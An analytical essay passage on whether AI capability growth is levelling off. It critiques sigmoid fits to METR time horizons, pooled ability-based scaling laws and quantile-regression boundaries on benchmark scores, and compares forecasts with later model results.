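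A ceiling on how much models can change people's opinions would not necessarily apply to how much they can change behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions after talking to a chatbot. In the larger of two studies, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the models and prompts that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero (0.05 in one study and 0.18 in the other). Prompting the model to use facts, which was among the best strategies for changing opinions, produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies in the second study.

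If there is a hard limit to persuasion, it may come from people rather than from models. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories that human persuadability has firm psychological limits, and they doubt that many people outside a paid study would sit through a long political argument with a chatbot. In the 2026 debating experiment, going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. If that rate continued, ten more points would take roughly 540 claims, far more than anyone could read in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

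## The view that progress over time is levelling off: sigmoid fits to time horizons

A flattening chart of performance against release date would be stronger evidence of a limit than a flat curve against model size alone, because it would mean that larger models, more training compute and better methods had together stopped helping. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that the best-known chart of this kind, METR's plot of time horizons, may soon flatten. Three months later, METR published a horizon more than four times as long as Ge and colleagues' simplest curve allows. The miss has more to do with how they fitted the curve than with the use of a sigmoid.

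### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives AI agents and human professionals the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded. Where METR has no valid human times, it uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29 percent of the current 228 tasks rely on such estimates. Each AI model attempts each task about six times.

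METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time in minutes, α reflects the model's ability and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50 percent, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is t = 2^(α/β). If α = 7 and β = 1, the horizon is 128 minutes, and the model would succeed on 27 percent of tasks twice as long and 73 percent of tasks half as long.

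The 50 percent success rate is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that were roughly that long, it solved a third every time, solved another third some of the time, and never solved the rest.

The second step fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. A straight line means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and on METR's original data it doubled every 196 days. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the first step doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't assume exponential growth.

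The fit combines models from different families. Ge and colleagues took 15 leading models from METR's data: eleven from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and one from xAI. The earliest is GPT-2, released in February 2019, and the latest is GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025.

### The case for a plateau

METR had considered a sigmoid but set it aside because the inflection point fell far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted one to the 15 time horizons and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025. If they are right, growth had begun to slow eight months before they wrote.

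They also offered a reason to expect progress to level off. They argue that models improved until about 2023 because developers scaled up data and model size, and that this source of progress then faded because scaling became too expensive. Progress continued because developers began training models to reason step by step before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. New technologies tend to improve fastest just after their introduction, so gains from reasoning should slow too.

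Their second model puts this into a formula:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base capabilities and reasoning capabilities are each modelled as a sigmoid function of release date, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base capabilities and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

The product of several sigmoids can look exponential for a long time, because a sigmoid in its early phase grows by a constant percentage each month, just as an exponential does. Suppose a capability is the product of three components that each double every year until they reach their limits, after three, six and nine years respectively. The total grows eightfold a year at first, then fourfold, then twofold, and then stops growing. On a chart with a dozen noisy points, those three stretches could easily pass for one straight line,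 and an analyst who extended it in year eight would be badly wrong by year ten. Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this for evenly spaced sigmoids. They conclude that anyone who extends METR's line is betting on further breakthroughs, which may well come but are not guaranteed by the trend.

This is a good argument against complacent extrapolation, but the theorem fits METR's data less well than the informal account does. In a pure product of sigmoids, the percentage growth rate can only fall, because each component's does. METR's horizons, however, have grown faster in recent years than before. The fitted model can accommodate this because its reasoning term switches on partway through, at which point the theorem no longer applies.

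### Where the simple sigmoid levels off

Ge and colleagues don't state the ceiling of their single sigmoid, but it can be inferred from the inflection point, where a logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling. METR estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. The curve must therefore be at about 105 minutes at its inflection point in early June, so its ceiling must be about 210 minutes, or three and a half hours.

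That figure is approximate but can't be far off. A sigmoid with this ceiling and midpoint, and a slope chosen to suit METR's data, gives about 131 minutes for GPT-5 and 166 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, while METR measured 138 and 173. On this curve, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the newest model in the data, had already covered about four-fifths of the distance to the ceiling.

### Minutes or logarithms

The statistical evidence for the sigmoid is its lower mean squared error, 27.37 squared minutes against 339.93 for METR's exponential. The typical error is therefore about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 for the exponential. Ge and colleagues caution against reading much into the comparison. They computed both errors on the same data used for fitting, and their curve has three adjustable parameters where METR's has two. METR's regression also minimizes squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while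 their sigmoid fit minimizes squared errors in the horizon itself, which is the measure used for the comparison.

This last difference matters most. Suppose a curve misses every model's horizon by 20 percent. The error is 0.4 seconds for GPT-2, whose horizon was about 2 seconds, and 35 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the newer model's squared error is about 27 million times as large. The four models released between April and November 2025 contribute about nine-tenths of the total squared error across all 15. If the errors are measured on the logarithms of the horizons instead, all 15 models contribute equally.

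A curve fitted to horizons in minutes can therefore miss the older models by a wide margin with little effect on its score. The reconstructed sigmoid gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 20 seconds in March 2023, whereas METR measured 5.4 minutes. It gives GPT-2 a horizon of less than a thousandth of a second.

The exponential scored poorly mainly because it underestimated four recent models. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the same horizons gives roughly 60, 80, 90 and 130 minutes for o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose measured horizons were 94, 109, 138 and 173 minutes. These four misses account for nearly all of the exponential's score of 339.93. They occurred because recent models had improved faster than the seven-month trend, which is a poor reason to conclude that progress was about to stop. A steeper exponential fitted to recent models would have closed much of the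 gap.

A log scale also suits the uncertainty in the measurements better. METR gives a 95 percent interval of 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for the first GPT-4 and 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Both intervals extend roughly a factor of two either side of the estimate, so the errors are about the same size on a log scale. In minutes, the second interval is more than forty times as wide. Ordinary least squares works best when all the points are equally uncertain, but fitting in minutes gives the most weight to the least precise measurements. A typical miss of 5 minutes is much less impressive when the most influential point could be off by more than an hour. Some of that uncertainty, though by no means all of it, is shared across models because they are all tested on the same tasks.

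A log fit also has a weakness, because it gives very old models a lot of influence. GPT-2 and GPT-3 lie so far from the other release dates that they supply about two-thirds of the information that fixes the slope of METR's line. A slowdown in the latest year would barely change that slope, and an R² of 0.98 over a period in which horizons grew five-thousandfold doesn't show that the trend will continue for the next twelve months. Ge and colleagues were right to want more emphasis on recent models, but a log fit restricted to those models would have achieved this without letting one or two of them dominate.

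Equal ratios between time horizons also don't always mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each task from AI models' results and found that tasks 2 to 30 minutes long are nearly all equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through this range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the steep rise before the supposed inflection point may reflect the tasks rather than the models. But Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, and rescaling their estimates of the models' underlying ability produced a chart almost identical to METR's.

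The errors reported for the second model also need careful interpretation. Its mean squared error is 203.69 with sigmoid components and 2,874.67 with exponential ones, and Ge and colleagues take this as a sign that sigmoid growth is more plausible. But the exponential version becomes METR's curve when its reasoning term is set to zero, so some choice of its parameters must match or improve on that curve's error of 339.93. Its reported error is eight times higher because Ge and colleagues fitted these models to the successes and failures on individual tasks, not to the horizons. Changing the fitting target can evidently shift the error far more than switching between the two shapes.

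### What later models scored

METR published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper. The estimate of 289 minutes (4.8 hours) was above the single sigmoid's ceiling, but the model was not among the 15 in the fit. The table compares this and later results with the values of the two curves on the date METR published each result. The last two columns are reconstructed from METR's horizons and the reported inflection point.

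| Model | METR published | Measured horizon in hours (95% interval) | Single sigmoid | Seven-month exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 (1.8 to 21) | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | about 6 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 (5 to 66) | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 (8.5 to 55) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The figures for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) and include METR's March correction of a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its estimates. Before the correction, METR put Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours. The intervals are wide largely because the newest models solve most of METR's long tasks. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

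The Opus 4.5 result alone didn't refute the sigmoid, because its interval extends well below the ceiling of about three and a half hours. The later rows also use a larger set of tasks, which METR introduced in January 2026. Re-scoring GPT-5 on the new tasks raised its time horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, slightly above the ceiling, although the model hadn't changed. Raising the ceiling by the same 55 percent, which is generous to the sigmoid, puts it at about 5.4 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 just includes that value. The interval for Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours, so the ceiling was clearly wrong.

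Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the paper first in a list of forecasts that predicted a levelling-off too early, ahead of repeated predictions that solar power installations would stop accelerating. That criticism of the single sigmoid is fair. But until late February 2026 the sigmoid's forecast was at or above that of METR's long-run exponential, which doubles every seven months, and both were far too low. The exponential would have done no better at predicting the results for Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Opus 4.6.

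The second model's projections stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, when the exponential reaches about five hours. The results in the table therefore count about equally against both. Unlike the exponential, the second model has a ceiling. Its reasoning component was halfway to its maximum in June 2026, so from then on reasoning could at most double the horizon, and base capabilities had little left to add. This puts the ceiling somewhere around ten hours. The estimate for Mythos Preview is above ten hours, but its interval extends below that.

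Evidence from the autumn is stronger. In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the update found that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Forty hours is about four times the second model's likely ceiling, a large gap even for measurements this noisy.

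An exponential described this period well, but it was steeper than the one Ge and colleagues criticized. In January 2026 METR reported a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. Extended from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks, that trend reaches 40 hours in December 2026. The estimate for models released since 2024 was 89 days, which would have reached 40 hours in August. In practice, the choice of doubling time therefore mattered more than the choice between an exponential and a sigmoid.

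Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. Their claim about fragility has held up better than their curves, since the seven-month forecast was also wrong, though it was too low. The version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract keeps the disclaimer, which fits the evidence better than the title does, and calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

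### Whether to expect another wave

According to the paper that proposes the multiplicative model, data alone can't show whether another advance as large as reasoning will arrive before the gains from reasoning run out. Some evidence supports treating reasoning as a separate wave. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. It found no such acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that allows no external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. If the recent speed-up comes from one technique applied to one kind of task, it could end when that technique stops producing gains.

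AI assistance with research may already be a third component of progress, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, estimated that scores on Anthropic's general capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But if METR is right, AI assistance belongs in the product alongside base capabilities and reasoning, and a model with only those two components would predict a plateau too early.

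For people who don't trust any such model, Astral Codex Ten proposes Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend of unknown cause will last, on average, about as long again as it already has. If the trend in AI progress began in 2019, the rule gives it another seven years and only a 22 percent chance of ending within two. The result depends heavily on the starting date. If the current trend began with the faster growth that METR finds from 2024 onwards, it was about two years old when the article appeared, and the rule gives a 50 percent chance of its ending within two more. The rule is therefore a weak basis for dismissing a plateau, though it doesn't favour one at any particular date either.

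Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the claim that scaling alone will produce general intelligence, interprets the Mythos Preview result differently. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he notes that METR's headline figure requires only 50 percent success and covers only software tasks. Before the March correction, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14.5 hours at 50 percent success but only about one hour at 80 percent. Neither point defends the predicted plateau against the Mythos Preview result, because Ge and colleagues fitted the same 50 percent horizons, and Marcus himself says that the 80 percent chart has the same general shape.

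He also suspects that much of the recent gain came from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checkers rather than from larger models. METR's chart can't show whether he is right, because it plots time horizons against release date rather than model size.

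## The view that pooled fits forecast well without showing a limit

Two developers can get very different results from the same compute in the same year, so several research groups have plotted test scores against estimated ability instead of compute. They estimate ability from each model's scores on many tests. Curves fitted this way can predict stronger models' scores from data on weaker ones, even across families, and they level off only at a test's maximum score.

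### From benchmark scores to ability

Ruan and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 because most families contain only three to five models, too few for a reliable fit. They collected scores for 77 open models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and similar skills. They used base models, which have had no post-training, to keep the comparison simple.

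Principal component analysis first reduces the eight scores to a few weighted combinations, or components, that capture most of the differences between models. The first component, roughly an average of all eight benchmarks, captured nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the first three captured about 97 percent. The second component emphasizes mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflects programming. A model's ability, S, is its position on these components.

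The second step relates ability to training compute C within each family f:

S = θ_f log C + ν_f

Here θ_f is the rate at which the family converts compute into ability, and ν_f sets its starting level. For the first component, this straight line explained more than 90 percent of the variation within families.

In the third step, a sigmoid converts ability into a score on some other task:

score = 1/(1 + e^−(βS + α))

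The constants β and α describe the task and are the same for every family. Families differ only in how compute translates into ability, so models from all of them can help fit the same sigmoid.

Suppose, for example, that ability is a single number and there are two families. Ability equals log₁₀ C − 22 in family A and 0.5 log₁₀ C − 9.5 in family B. The task has β = 2 and α = −4.

| Training compute | Ability, family A | Score, family A | Ability, family B | Score, family B |
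|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 1 | 12% | 2 | 50% |
| 10^24 | 2 | 50% | 2.5 | 73% |
| 10^25 | 3 | 88% | 3 | 88% |
| 10^26 | 4 | 98% | 3.5 | 95% |

At 10^23 operations, family A scores 12 percent and family B scores 50, so a single curve of score against compute would fit neither. When score is plotted against ability instead, all eight models lie on the same curve. Ruan and colleagues also express a model's ability as the compute that a reference family, Llama 2, would need to match it. In the example, family B's smallest model used 10^23 operations, and family A would need 10^24 to match it.

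In family A, each tenfold increase in compute adds exactly one unit of ability, but the score rises by 38 points, then 38, then 10. Someone who saw only the scores might think the family's ability was nearing a limit.

### How well the forecasts did

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to the 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 operations, the amount used for Llama-2-7B, and tested them on the 30 models trained with more. They chose four tasks that other researchers had called emergent because success seemed to appear suddenly at a certain model size: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. For the two arithmetic tasks, they cut the threshold to a quarter of that amount because too many of the 47 models were already close to perfect. The curves often predicted where scores would take off, even when the fitted models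 did little better than chance. Curves based on training compute had much larger errors on the held-out models.

The team also published its formulas in May 2024 and checked them in September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions were accurate. In another test, the team predicted GPT-4's performance on multi-step agent tasks from models that scored at least 10 points lower. It could not have used a compute-based curve for this test because OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute GPT-4 took.

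Predicting a model's score on a new task requires its scores on the standard benchmarks, so the model must already have been trained. Forecasting an untrained model's score from its planned compute also requires the family's own θ and ν, which may be estimated from three or four data points.

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, tried to solve this problem by letting families differ in only one respect. In their formula, each skill depends on the logarithm of model size, the logarithm of the number of training tokens, and the product of the two. All families share the same slopes, but each has its own constant, which absorbs data quality, post-training and other family-specific factors, so a single model is enough to place a new family on the scale. They tested the formula on 12 benchmarks and 30 families, leaving out one family at a time, and its average errors were similar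 to or lower than those of a competing formula based on size and training tokens.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, keep the shared slopes but treat each family's constant as a random draw from a normal distribution. This lets them calculate prediction intervals instead of single figures. For an untested family, the interval has to allow for the whole spread between families. Their proof that the estimates converge on the true values assumes a growing number of families, so adding more models from existing families would not be enough. They criticize the 2024 method for giving each pairing of family and benchmark its own scaling coefficient, which leaves too many coefficients to estimate from the available data.

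Measurement error is another problem. Principal component analysis treats every difference in scores as a difference in ability, even when a model loses points because it handles one benchmark's answer format badly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) separates ability from measurement error with a "structured capabilities model", in which model size influences several abilities and each score reflects those abilities plus an error specific to the test.

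Kearns compared the approaches on 4,395 models and 19 reasoning subtasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. For each subtask, Kearns estimated ability from the other 18, fitted the prediction formula to the lowest 80 percent of scores and predicted the highest 20 percent. The errors below are mean squared errors on a transformed scale with no upper limit.

| Predictor | Error on the lowest 80% | Error on the highest 20% |
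|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Principal components, as in Ruan and colleagues | 0.91 | 1.47 |
| Model size alone | 1.70 | 3.56 |

Both measures of ability predict far better than size does. The advantage of correcting for measurement error is much less certain, because it is not statistically significant (p = 0.64) and about 70 percent of it comes from one of the 19 subtasks. All three methods did worse on the strongest models than on the data used for fitting, and the error from using size alone roughly doubled.

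### Leaving out whole families

A harder test is to predict a family that played no part in the fit. *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) did this with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The team took 34 language models from seven families and gave them all the same visual training, producing more than 150 trained versions. They then related average accuracy on image tasks to the language model's ability S, estimated from text benchmarks, and the amount of visual training data D:

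accuracy = A·S + (B₀ − B₁·S) ln D + P₀

Better language models start higher, and if B₁ is positive they gain less from additional visual data. The team held out Qwen3, DeepSeek, Falcon3 and Gemma-2 one at a time and predicted each from the remaining families. The predictions closely matched the held-out models and usually ranked them correctly by size, though a few measurements were noticeably off.

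In a related test, the formula had an average error of 1.23 percentage points on two versions of Qwen2.5-72B, the largest models in the study, compared with 1.29 on the 32 models used to fit it. In a pooled fit to the training loss of two model families, using ability instead of parameter count cut the average error from 0.0383 to 0.0087.

Some of this success is due to the design. All the models went through identical visual training, whereas a typical pooled fit compares systems whose developers made different choices at every stage. Even so, when the team fitted the families separately, one unit of text ability corresponded to 36 points of accuracy for Llama and 25 for Qwen3.

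### One scale for easy and hard tests

Ruan and colleagues measure ability as a weighted sum of benchmark scores, so their measure has an upper limit. Once models get full marks on all eight benchmarks, their measured ability stops rising, however much better they become. A similar problem soon arose on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that supplied many of the scores. Cai and colleagues report that models began to saturate its original tests, and the organizers replaced them with harder ones.

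Ho and colleagues get round the problem by estimating the difficulty of the tests along with the ability of the models. This is the method behind the capability score that they used to measure algorithmic progress. Their formula is

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is the logistic curve, which runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope shows how sharply scores rise around that point, and it is low for a test that mixes easy and hard questions.

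The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model was scored on every benchmark, but enough were scored on several to connect them all. If some models have scores on both an easy and a medium benchmark, and others on both the medium and a hard one, the medium benchmark links the easy and hard ones even if no model has scores on both. Multiplying or shifting the whole scale would not change the predictions, so Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI publishes a continually updated version, on a different numerical scale, as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

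The capabilities of the first three models below are the published estimates. The fourth model and the two tests are invented. The tests have difficulties of 1 and 3, and both have a slope of 3.

| Model | Capability | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 86% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 96% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 99% | 26% |
| Hypothetical successor | 3.20 | 99.9% | 65% |

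The steps in capability are nearly equal, but progress seems to be over by GPT-5 on the easy test and has barely begun on the hard test. An analyst could fit a sigmoid closely to either column and predict the last row quite accurately, but the level at which either curve flattens would not be evidence about the models.

The capability scale has no upper end as long as people keep writing harder tests. It also agrees fairly well with METR's time horizon. A linear fit between capability and the logarithm of the horizon explained 85 percent of the variation. It gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, compared with METR's measurement of 2 hours and 17 minutes.

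### Where the levelling off comes from

Most of these researchers fixed the top of the sigmoid before fitting it. Cai and colleagues, Kearns, and Ho and colleagues all set it at 100 percent. Ruan and colleagues allowed a scale factor between 0.8 and 1, so their procedure could not have detected a ceiling below 80 percent, and the fitted value was usually 1. Accurate predictions from these fits therefore can't count as evidence for a limit on what the models can do.

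The pooled fits also aren't evidence that no limit exists. The formulas in Kearns and in Cai and colleagues assume that ability rises linearly with the logarithm of size, so their fits could not have shown a limit. Ruan and colleagues and Ho and colleagues provide better evidence, because they estimated ability without using compute and then found that it rose linearly with log compute within families. But those lines rest on a handful of models per family and would not show a bend beyond the largest model.

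A formula can have a small error on the data it was fitted to and still be unreliable outside that range, as the one for vision-language models shows. With the values fitted to base models, it predicts that additional visual data stops helping when text ability reaches about 2 and does harm beyond that. No model in the study came near that level, since even the 72-billion-parameter ones were described only as having an ability above 0.6. Presumably nobody believes that more visual data will harm better language models. The formula summarises the models in the study well, but its behaviour at an ability of 2 is a by-product of the term chosen to describe them.

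If a model family were reaching a real limit on ability, its largest models would fall below the family's straight line on hard tests as well as easy ones. When scores flatten near 100 percent on one benchmark while the same models keep improving on a harder one, this suggests that the first benchmark is saturated.

Even if capability rises in a straight line with log compute, the cost of compute could still limit it. Ho and colleagues find that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If capability rose with compute at the average rate in the LLaMA families, a gain of 0.55 with no improvement in methods would take about 26 times as much compute, and a gain of 1.1 would take about 700 times as much.

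### Does the choice of tests matter?

Any estimate of ability depends on which benchmarks go into it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. A single score also hides specialization. Claude models did better than their capability score predicts on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

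The weights on individual benchmarks can be unstable. In *What Transfers from Text to Vision?*, the benchmark on evaluating Boolean expressions had the most negative weight of the 40 text benchmarks, as if skill at it made a model worse with images. When the team refitted the formula six times with different benchmarks or families left out, that weight was positive four times and negative twice. Across the 40 benchmarks, 25 had a positive weight in at least five of the refits, six had a negative weight in at least five, and nine changed sign too often to classify.

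The forecasts depend much less on the selection. Removing every text benchmark that correlated above 0.9 with any image benchmark raised the error on the 72-billion-parameter models only from 1.23 to 1.57 points. Benchmark scores overlap so much that the remaining ones can capture most of what a missing benchmark measured. This answers the objection for someone who wants a forecast, but is less reassuring for someone who wants to interpret S as a particular mental capacity and look for its limit.

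When few models do well on a new benchmark, nearly all the data lie on the flat bottom of its sigmoid. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the benchmark's difficulty in this case. Forecasts for such a benchmark will tend to be too low, so a capability may look further off than it is.

### Is ability just another name for scale?

Kearns objects that the main component found by Ruan and colleagues mostly reflects model size. In Kearns's data, the component accounted for at least 73 percent of the variation however the subtasks were chosen, and it correlated strongly with the number of parameters. If it reflects only size, the finding that ability rises in line with log compute is close to circular.

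If the component measured only model size, it should predict no better than size does, yet its error on the strongest models was less than half as large. Some of that advantage could come from the amount of training data, which parameter count leaves out, so the component may still largely measure total compute. Even then, the scores would level off because of the sigmoid, but the case for treating ability as a quantity separate from compute would be weaker than the smooth curves suggest.

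The number of abilities a fit finds also depends on how it assumes scores rise with ability. When the formula made scores rise in a straight line, Kearns found one dominant factor. With a logistic curve, Kearns found three substantial factors, whether or not the formula included model size. These factors began to rise at successively larger model sizes. The first covers simple tasks such as counting objects, the second includes formal reasoning and spotting sarcasm, and the third involves keeping track of changes over many steps. Scores on a benchmark made up mostly of tasks from the first group would level off just as models were starting to improve at the third.

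### Families unlike those in the data

Placing a new family from one model assumes that families share the same slopes, which may not be right. Ho and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in compute added 0.41 to capability in the first LLaMA family, 0.46 in LLaMA 2 and 0.28 in LLaMA 3.1. Over a hundredfold increase in compute, using the LLaMA 2 rate for LLaMA 3.1 would overestimate capability by 0.37, about two-thirds of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With four models in each family, some of the difference in rates may be noise, but the difference is still a reason to collect two or three models from a new family before forecasting far ahead.

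The tests that leave out a model family are encouraging, but the omitted families were built at about the same time as the others and in broadly similar ways. Forecasting across a new training method is a harder test. Ho and colleagues simulated such a test by fitting the trend in leading models' capabilities up to September 2024 and extending it for a year. They chose that date because OpenAI was about to release its first reasoning model. The forecast was slightly too low, and every model that advanced the frontier after the cutoff was a reasoning model.

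## The view that the best scores at each level of compute mark a provisional boundary

A claim about a capability ceiling concerns the best systems, so the curve should be fitted near the top of the data rather than through the middle, where an ordinary fit runs. At any level of compute, most models score well below the best ones because their developers had worse data, used weaker post-training or had other goals. If the average levels off at 40 percent while a few models with the same compute score 60 percent, then 40 percent can't be the most that this compute allows.

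Ecologists ran into the same problem with field data. In *Estimating effects of limiting factors with regression quantiles*, Cade, Terrell and Schroeder (1999) studied how the acorn crop depends on the amount of oak in the forest canopy. A forest with plenty of oak can still have a poor crop if it lacks something that nobody measured, so the effect of oak is clearest near the largest crops, where nothing else limits production. The estimated effects were larger near the 90th to 95th percentile than at the average. For language models, training compute corresponds to the amount of oak, and the recipe corresponds to the unmeasured factor.

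### Fitting a line near the top

The standard tool is *quantile regression*, which fits a curve to a chosen percentile of the data. Koenker (2016), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, recalls developing it with Gib Bassett in the 1970s by extending an older method that fits a line through the median. It works by penalizing misses unequally. For the 98th percentile, the penalty is

- 0.98 × distance, for a model above the curve
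- 0.02 × distance, for a model below it

Suppose 100 models have the same training compute, and an analyst considers raising the line by one point. Each model above the line would then be one point closer to it, which lowers the total penalty by 0.98. Each model below the line would be one point further away, which raises the total penalty by 0.02.

| Models above the line | Penalty saved | Penalty added | Better to |
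|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.90 | 1.90 | raise the line |
| 2 | 1.96 | 1.96 | leave it |
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.98 | lower it |

The line settles where two models are above it and 98 are below, regardless of how far above it those two are. A model that scores 95 has the same influence as one that scores 65, whereas in an ordinary least-squares fit the higher score would pull the line upwards.

This matters because some of the highest scores are suspect. Zhang and colleagues, whose capability boundaries are percentiles of this kind, give the example of Benchmaxx, a model built on Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B. It scored 48 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems, while the next best model with the same base scored 8 percent. They didn't investigate the cause, but a real improvement in method would normally show up in other developers' models too.

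The maximum also depends on how many models people build. If scores at some level of compute are normally distributed with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of 10 models will score about 55 on average and the best of 1,000 about 72. The 98th percentile is about 60.5 in both cases. In the leaderboard data that Zhang and colleagues used, 197 models from the first quarter of 2025 were derived from Llama 3 8B and only 10 from Llama 2 70B, so a curve through the maxima would partly reflect how popular each base model is.

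A percentile avoids these problems because it does not have to cover the very best systems. By definition, about 2 percent of the models used in the fit should be above the boundary.

### Boundaries for six tests

Zhang and colleagues used about 5,000 existing results, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and evaluated more than 2,000 other models themselves. Almost all of these models are post-trained, many by people who started from a published base model. The horizontal axis is the compute used to pretrain the base model, so every derivative of Llama 3 8B has the same position on it, however much post-training it received.

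The boundary is a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute, and its upper limit is estimated from the data and can be anywhere up to 100 percent. The published estimates, however, are for the boundary at 10^24 operations, not for its upper limit.

The table compares those estimates with median scores. The medians come from *At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the estimated 0.98-quantile boundary reaches 0.539 accuracy*, an unsigned reanalysis of the released data that also reproduced all six boundaries.

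| Test | What it contains | Median | 98th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | explicit instructions about format | 54% | 83% |
| BBH | 23 varied reasoning and language tasks | 55% | 70% |
| MATH Level 5 | hard school competition problems | 21% | 54% |
| GPQA | expert-level science questions | 31% | 42% |
| MuSR | murder mysteries and other long puzzles | 42% | 53% |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge questions with ten options | 41% | 56% |

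On MATH, the best models already scored 33 points above the median for the same compute, so the median was not a limit.

To see whether the boundaries held for later models, Zhang and colleagues fitted each boundary to models from one period and applied it to models from the next. They divided the later models into bands by compute and counted how many were at or below the old boundary. A perfect boundary would have 98 percent of the models at or below it in every band. The sigmoid missed this target by 2.2 percentage points on average, and a constant that ignored compute missed by 3.6.

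A small miss is weak evidence for the boundary, because a useless one drawn at a score of 100 percent would have every model below it and miss the target by only 2.0 points. The quantile-regression penalty is a better measure because it also grows when the line is far above the models. On later models, the sigmoid's penalty was 21 percent lower than that of a constant line (0.0049 against 0.0062), so knowing a model's compute does help to predict the top scores. But a more flexible rising curve did just as well on this measure, so the data give little reason to prefer the sigmoid's exact shape, including the level at which it flattens.

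### Which boundaries moved

The four periods were everything up to June 2024, the third and fourth quarters of 2024, and the first quarter of 2025. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the target from one period to the next for BBH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro. The gap was larger for MATH and, to a lesser extent, IFEval.

Another page of the reanalysis, *Unlike the stable boundaries for BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, and MUSR*, allows a comparison between the share of models above each boundary in the period used for the fit and the share in the next period. The figures are approximate and combine the three pairs of periods.

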